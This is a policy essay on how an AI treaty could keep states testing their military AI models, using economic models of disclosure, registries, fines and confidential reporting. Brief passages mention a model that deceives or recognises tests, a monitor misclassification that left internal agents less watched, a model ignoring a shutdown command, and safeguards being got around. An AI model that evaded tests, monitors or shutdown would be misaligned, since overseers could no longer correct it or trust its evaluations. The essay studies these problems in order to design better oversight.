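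Scher and colleagues propose limits on AI training that don't rely on tests. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitored runs of more than 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the ban would cover new training runs of that size. A state caught breaking the rules could face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and eventually action to disrupt its project.

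The draft treaty sets fixed limits because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities. As a side effect, a state gains very little by remaining ignorant. The limit is the same whether its tests went well, went badly or never happened, so confirming a suspected fault brings no extra penalty. However, the draft allows states to keep using existing AI systems, and a ministry that already has a faulty one would be under no pressure to find out.

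Test results could start to matter when states discuss lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping them until researchers have built a track record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI systems behave as intended. A state impatient to resume training would then want many published successes and have less reason to fund tests that might reveal another failure.

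## Which rules would keep states testing?

Under a reporting duty, the ministry in the invented example expected to lose 38 by testing and 30 by not testing. A treaty could close that gap by making states lose more when they don't test, or less when a test brings bad news. Nobody has measured how either approach affects governments' AI tests. The evidence comes from American pollution law, mathematical models of firms, and a few early trials at AI companies.

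### Catching states that hide results

One way to strengthen a reporting duty is to punish states that break it. Dahm and colleagues modelled this for a firm whose product may have side effects. The firm can pay for a test, and the result may be good, bad or inconclusive. The law requires it to disclose a bad result, but it can pretend to have none. An agency inspects the products of firms that disclose nothing and sometimes discovers the side effects. When it does, it also learns whether the firm knew about them, and fines the firm if it knew.

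At any inspection rate, a large enough fine makes firms disclose their bad results. The fine also makes testing less attractive, because a firm can no longer profit by hiding what it finds. Once the fine has stopped all concealment, raising it further changes nothing, because no firm pays it.

Inspections also give firms less reason to test. When inspectors examine the product of a firm that has reported no test results and find no problems, customers trust the product more. A firm that never tested therefore gets some of the trust that a good test result would have earned it.

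In one example, a firm sells to two customers, one more cautious than the other, and its tests are free. With no enforcement, both customers buy only if the firm publishes a good result. The total benefit to the firm and its customers, after subtracting side effects and the cost of inspections, is 480. Three ways of enforcing disclosure all make the firm honest, but have different results:

- With a fine of 990 and a 34% chance that inspectors detect a bad product, the less cautious customer trusts a silent firm. The firm still tests to win over the other customer, and the benefit rises to 505.
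- With a fine of 300 and a 63% chance of detection, both customers trust a silent firm. It stops testing, and the benefit is 451.
- With a fine of 5,000 and a 9% chance of detection, neither customer trusts a silent firm. The firm tests as before, but the inspections cost money, and the benefit is 439.

Dahm and colleagues then add a second, slightly more profitable firm under the same rules. A fine of 990 is too small to stop it from hiding bad results. Raising the fine to 1,000 and the chance of detection to 36% would make it disclose them, but its customer would then assume that silence meant it had no bad results, so it would stop testing. The combined benefit from both firms would fall from 1,227 to 933. A very large fine with few inspections would keep both firms testing and disclosing bad results, but the benefit would be only 1,161. Under the best policy here, the fine is therefore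 below the maximum and some concealment continues.

These numbers show only what can happen, and Dahm and colleagues report that enforcement was often beneficial in the examples they explored. But a treaty could have the same problem. If its inspectors were good enough to reassure allies about untested models, a ministry would have less reason to test its own.

### A public registry of tests

If outsiders could see which states had run tests, a state with a bad result couldn't pretend it hadn't run any. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, studied this idea for drug trials, where selective reporting was a known problem. They cite a study of antidepressants that found firms had published 36 of the 37 trials regulators considered positive, but only 3 of the 36 regulators considered negative or questionable.

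In their model, a trial either shows whether a drug is as good as its competitor or is inconclusive. The firm can hide a result but can't forge one. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that the drug is as good, and that 80% of trials are conclusive. The firm's profit is 100 if doctors are certain that the drug is as good, 25 if they think there is an even chance, and zero if they are certain that it is worse. (Profit is 100 times the square of the probability.) The model then gives these results:

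| Rule | Most the firm would pay for a trial | What doctors learn |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 38.9 | Good results |
| Compulsory registry | 16.7 | Good results, and who ran a trial |
| Compulsory registry and voluntary results database | 20 | All results |
| Voluntary results database alone | 45 | All results |

Even with a registry, a firm can hide a bad result by claiming that its trial was inconclusive. A registry also discourages trials, because it lets a firm prove that it hasn't run one. Without that proof, doctors who see no good result suspect the firm of hiding a bad one and lower their estimate from 50% to 17%. Their estimate stays at 50% if the registry shows that the firm ran no trial. In this example, profit grows faster as doctors become more confident. If it grew only in proportion to their confidence, the registry would stop even trials that cost nothing.

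The results database ends concealment because a firm with an inconclusive trial will post it to show that it isn't hiding something worse. Doctors can then conclude that a missing result is a bad one. If there is no registry, they can draw the same conclusion about a firm that never ran a trial, so a firm loses a lot by not testing. But this works only if doctors are sceptical and know that the firm had good reason to run a trial. If they infer nothing from a missing result, a database alone has no effect.

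A registry would deter the ministry from testing as much as a reporting duty would. The ministry's test is always right, so if rivals saw that it had tested and published nothing, they would know it had found a fault. Scepticism about states that publish nothing would work better, but half the states in the example can't test, so rivals can't treat silence as proof of a fault. Giving those states free tests would make silence harder to explain for states that could already test.

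### Charging states that don't test

In their paper on enforcement, Dahm and colleagues suggest that regulators could also fine firms for not having looked, but leave the analysis to future research. In the ministry's case, the penalty would have to be above 8, like the legal penalty for not looking, but it wouldn't have to be money. Allies could, for example, stop sharing some technology with a state that refused to test.

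A charge of 8 is enough only if all ministries estimate the same risk. In the earlier variation, the worried ministries, which put the chance of a fault at 50%, expected to lose 62 by testing. If all the others tested, a worried ministry that refused would lose 30 plus the charge, so the charge would have to exceed 32 for all of them to test.

A charge for not testing would also fall on states that can't test. If the treaty exempted them, worried ministries would claim they couldn't test either. The treaty could instead offer every state a free outside tester and charge only those that refused.

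A ministry could still avoid the charge and obtain a certificate by running a weak test. Suppose such a test costs as much as the real one but finds only one fault in five. The ministry expects to lose 38 with the real test. With the weak one, it expects to lose only about 9 if rivals take a clean result at face value, and about 33 even if they know exactly how weak the test is.

A testing duty therefore has to specify what states test and how. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. It compares four older models on chemistry questions related to weapons. OpenAI's o1 complied with only 10–15% of dangerous requests but answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly. A test of its refusals would have been reassuring, even though someone who got around its safeguards could have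 exploited its knowledge. The paper proposes that companies test each model with and without safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues admit that their proposal mainly addresses misuse and that capability tests may reveal little about a model that deceives people. A treaty can't easily prescribe a test for deception in advance, because the model may recognise the test. Testers need the freedom to follow up on odd results, and a ministry that fears what it might find won't use that freedom well.

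### Outside testers

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. This would let them find faults that depend on how a company uses its model. In three weeks at Anthropic, for instance, METR found that changing a single setting caused the company's systems to misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, which made the agents much less likely to be monitored. A tester with only a copy of the model could not have found this. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

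An embedded tester takes away some of the developer's control over how thoroughly its models are tested. For a military laboratory, the nearest precedent is nuclear inspection. As Charnock and colleagues note, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work at agreed points inside nuclear facilities, and states must approve each inspector. A ministry might accept testers from an ally or a neutral country on similar terms, but would probably not let a rival's staff examine a secret model.

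The terms of access could also defeat its purpose. Charnock and colleagues mention clauses that would reassure developers by letting them withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. Under such a clause, a ministry could learn of a fault and repair it, but other states would never hear of it. Redaction carries a similar risk, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They also recommend continuous assessments, since a developer's systems change constantly.

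If hosting evaluators is voluntary, the developers that agree to it take on risks that others avoid. Their records may also end up in court, as when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to give evaluators less access. A voluntary treaty would have the same weakness, and the states most worried about their models would be the least likely to invite evaluators.

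#### Testing each other's models

A state can test a model that its rival has released without an invitation. Companies already test each other's products to get them banned. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) describes how Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation in 2002 because a cable contained cadmium, reputedly after a tip from a competitor. Sony lost $110 million in revenue. Testing a single computer for six restricted substances could cost the authorities up to $200,000, whereas competitors already have the equipment and know where to look.

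In Plambeck and Taylor's model, a little testing by the regulator doesn't increase the chance of catching a bad product, because competitors test less in response. A lot of regulator testing stops competitors from testing and can lead firms to take less care. Testing by competitors works best in a market with a moderate number of strong brands. Competitors don't test a weak product, because they would gain little from its removal from the market. Higher fines make firms more careful, but fines above a certain level reduce the chance of catching a bad product, presumably because competitors expect to find fewer of them.

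Testing by rival states would make ignorance less useful. A ministry that uses a released model gains little by not testing it if a rival is likely to publish its faults anyway. The American and British tests of Kimi K3 show that governments do test foreign companies' models. But while in Plambeck and Taylor's model a firm that finds a fault in a competitor's product always gains by reporting it, a state may prefer to keep the fault secret and exploit it in a war. Somebody both sides trusted would also need to check rivals' reports. And a state can avoid being tested by rivals if it doesn't release its model.

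Testers of released models also need protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, and that companies had suspended some researchers' accounts. It warned that this would push researchers towards studying less serious risks. It proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people doing research in good faith. Universities or nonprofit organisations could decide who qualified, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers. Governments could agree by treaty to guarantee this protection for one another's testers.

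### Going easier on those who report

A treaty could also reduce what a state loses by reporting a fault itself. In the basic example, the ministry has a 30% chance of finding a fault, so it will test if the treaty reduces its loss from reporting one by more than 26.7. A smaller reduction is enough if outsiders may find the fault first. If outside testers examine half of all untested models for free, a ministry that waits for them expects to lose 33. It will test its own model instead if it loses at least 16.7 less by reporting a fault than by having an outsider find it. If outsiders examine every untested model, a difference of 6.7 is enough. If there is no difference, the ministry would rather leave the testing to them.

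Dana, whose model showed how fear of liability can discourage tests, proposed a bargain of this kind for makers of products containing nanoparticles. Companies that tested their products voluntarily would get some protection from claims that they should have tested more, but not from claims that they withheld bad results or misled regulators. Regulators would oversee the tests, and the public would have access to the main findings. Instead of blocking lawsuits, the government could subsidise liability insurance, so that injured people would still receive compensation.

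Companies would probably enrol the products they expected to sell most or suspected of being dangerous, because those carried the greatest liability. This would help greatly with AI, where a reporting duty alone discourages testing by the ministries that suspect a fault. The first company would be harder to attract than later ones, because once it has tested a material, its competitors face a greater risk that somebody will find the same danger in their products. Dana therefore suggests offering more relief to companies that join early.

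If companies got relief for tests they ran after putting a product on sale, some would skip the tests they used to run beforehand. Dana proposes granting relief only to companies that do both, although some would then decide the relief wasn't worth the expense and not test at all. A ministry with similar protection might also deploy a model before testing it.

Dana considered an international version unlikely in the near future, because liability is a national matter and no international agency could oversee the tests. With AI testing, governments also can't stop newspapers from writing about a reported fault or members of parliament from demanding a resignation, even if they promise each other not to impose sanctions over it.

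#### What happened with pollution audits

American states have tried something similar for companies that audit their own compliance with environmental law. Some states passed privilege laws, which keep the audit results out of legal proceedings. Some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found and reported themselves, and many states did both. A milder policy, modelled on guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reduced penalties for companies that reported a violation within 21 days and corrected it within 60.

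*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic emissions and government inspections across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. Privilege laws lowered emissions by about 16% in one statistical model and 8% a year in another, and lowered inspections by 5–15%. The milder policy also reduced inspections and seems to have reduced emissions, though the effect on emissions was not always statistically significant. Complete immunity raised emissions by about 12% in one model and 4.5% a year in the other, and raised inspections by 7–17%. Guerrero and Innes think that modest protection encouraged companies to audit themselves and fix problems early, while complete immunity gave them too little reason to avoid violations.

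However, they measured pollution, not how often companies audited themselves. The effects of the two kinds of law are also hard to separate, because 20 of the 22 states with immunity laws had privilege laws too. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, describe a survey that found no effect on how much companies audited or disclosed. Both worked for the EPA, which opposed these laws, but the survey came from an organisation of state legislatures. If the survey was right, something other than extra audits must explain the fall in emissions. For a treaty, the evidence suggests that limited protection may help but complete protection is risky.

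### Keeping bad results confidential

A state may be more willing to report a fault if its rivals don't hear about it. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give their full methods and results to government AI safety institutes when publishing the details would be dangerous, and that the institutes then publish summaries. A neutral body could play this role between states and warn other users of the same model without naming the state that found the fault.

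Confidentiality works by sparing the ministry the extra penalty of 40 that comes with public proof. Suppose rivals know that the ministry has tested but see no results from any state. If no faults leak, the ministry expects to lose 26 by testing. It will keep testing as long as fewer than one fault in three leaks.

The greater danger is that states with good results will publish them. Outsiders would then suspect that any tested state that stayed silent had found faults, and the ministry would again expect to lose 38 by testing. The neutral body could prevent this by also keeping secret which states had tested, so that outsiders couldn't tell a silent state with faults from one that couldn't test. But then it couldn't run a public registry, and outsiders couldn't see which states were avoiding tests.

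The body could also give the same certificate to every state that has tested its model and repaired any fault. If rivals trust the certificate, a state that never had a fault gains little by saying so. But rivals may not trust it, because they would have to believe both that the test was good and that the repair worked.

### Rewards and graded penalties

African governments could get vaccine by reporting meningitis. Similarly, a state that reported a faulty AI model might get engineers to help repair it, or safeguards that another country had developed. In the ministry's case, the help would have to be worth more than 26.7 for each fault it reported. A reward for completing a test, whatever the result, would have to be worth more than 8.

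Rewarding reports of faults directs more of the help to states with faulty models, but it also encourages them to report trivial faults. Helping a rival repair a fault in its cyber weapon makes the weapon more reliable, so states would probably offer this kind of help only to allies, or only for faults that could start a war by accident.

The treaty could also reserve its heaviest response for the most serious faults. If only one fault in five brought the extra penalty of 40, the ministry would expect to lose 28.4 by testing, so it would test. A graded response wouldn't persuade a ministry that already fears its model has a serious fault, because any fault it found would probably bring the full penalty. States would also argue over how serious a fault was. If a model ignored a shutdown command, a ministry might call that a software bug, so someone else would have to grade the fault.

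### Two versions of the same treaty

These remedies can work against each other, so they are best compared as complete packages. Of the 50 states in the earlier example that can test, half have worried ministries and half have confident ones that see only a 10% chance of a fault. Their models contain about 15 faults between them. Two versions of a treaty both charge 20 to any state that doesn't test, including those that can't.

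In the open version, every result is published, and rivals react to a proven fault as before. In the confidential version, results go to a neutral body, which gives the same certificate to every state that has tested its model and repaired any fault, but one in ten faults still leaks. A cautious assumption is that rivals give states no credit for repairs.

| | Open version | Confidential version |
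|---|---|---|
| Confident ministry's expected loss if it tests | 14 | 29 |
| Worried ministry's expected loss if it tests | 62 | 25 |
| Expected loss if it doesn't test | 57 | 50 |
| Faults that states find | 2 or 3 | 15 |
| Faults that become public | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |

The worried ministries pay the charge and stay ignorant under the open version. Under the confidential version, every ministry that can test does, and would even without the charge. Worried ministries expect to lose less than confident ones because they find more faults to repair. They also have a reason to test thoroughly, since repairing a fault is worth 20 to them and they lose about 11 from the risk of a leak.

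The confidential version has two serious weaknesses. First, a confident ministry with a clean result would gain about 28 by publishing it, and if many did so, the worried ministries would stop testing unless the charge was much higher. Second, ministries would have less reason to prevent faults. Under the open version, a ministry that tests loses 140 through its rivals' reaction if it has a fault, compared with about 11 under the confidential version. Guerrero and Innes found the same danger with complete immunity. A treaty could reduce this danger by publishing faults that a state failed to repair by a deadline or had already reported before.

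The open version becomes much better if the charge is above 32, because all the capable states then test and all 15 faults become public, provided the treaty can also prevent weak tests. The choice therefore depends on how severely other states can punish a refusal to test. If a treaty on military AI could impose no more than a declaration, like the one Costa Rica received for its missing environmental assessment, the confidential version would be better. The open version suits models that companies have released, because outsiders can test those anyway.
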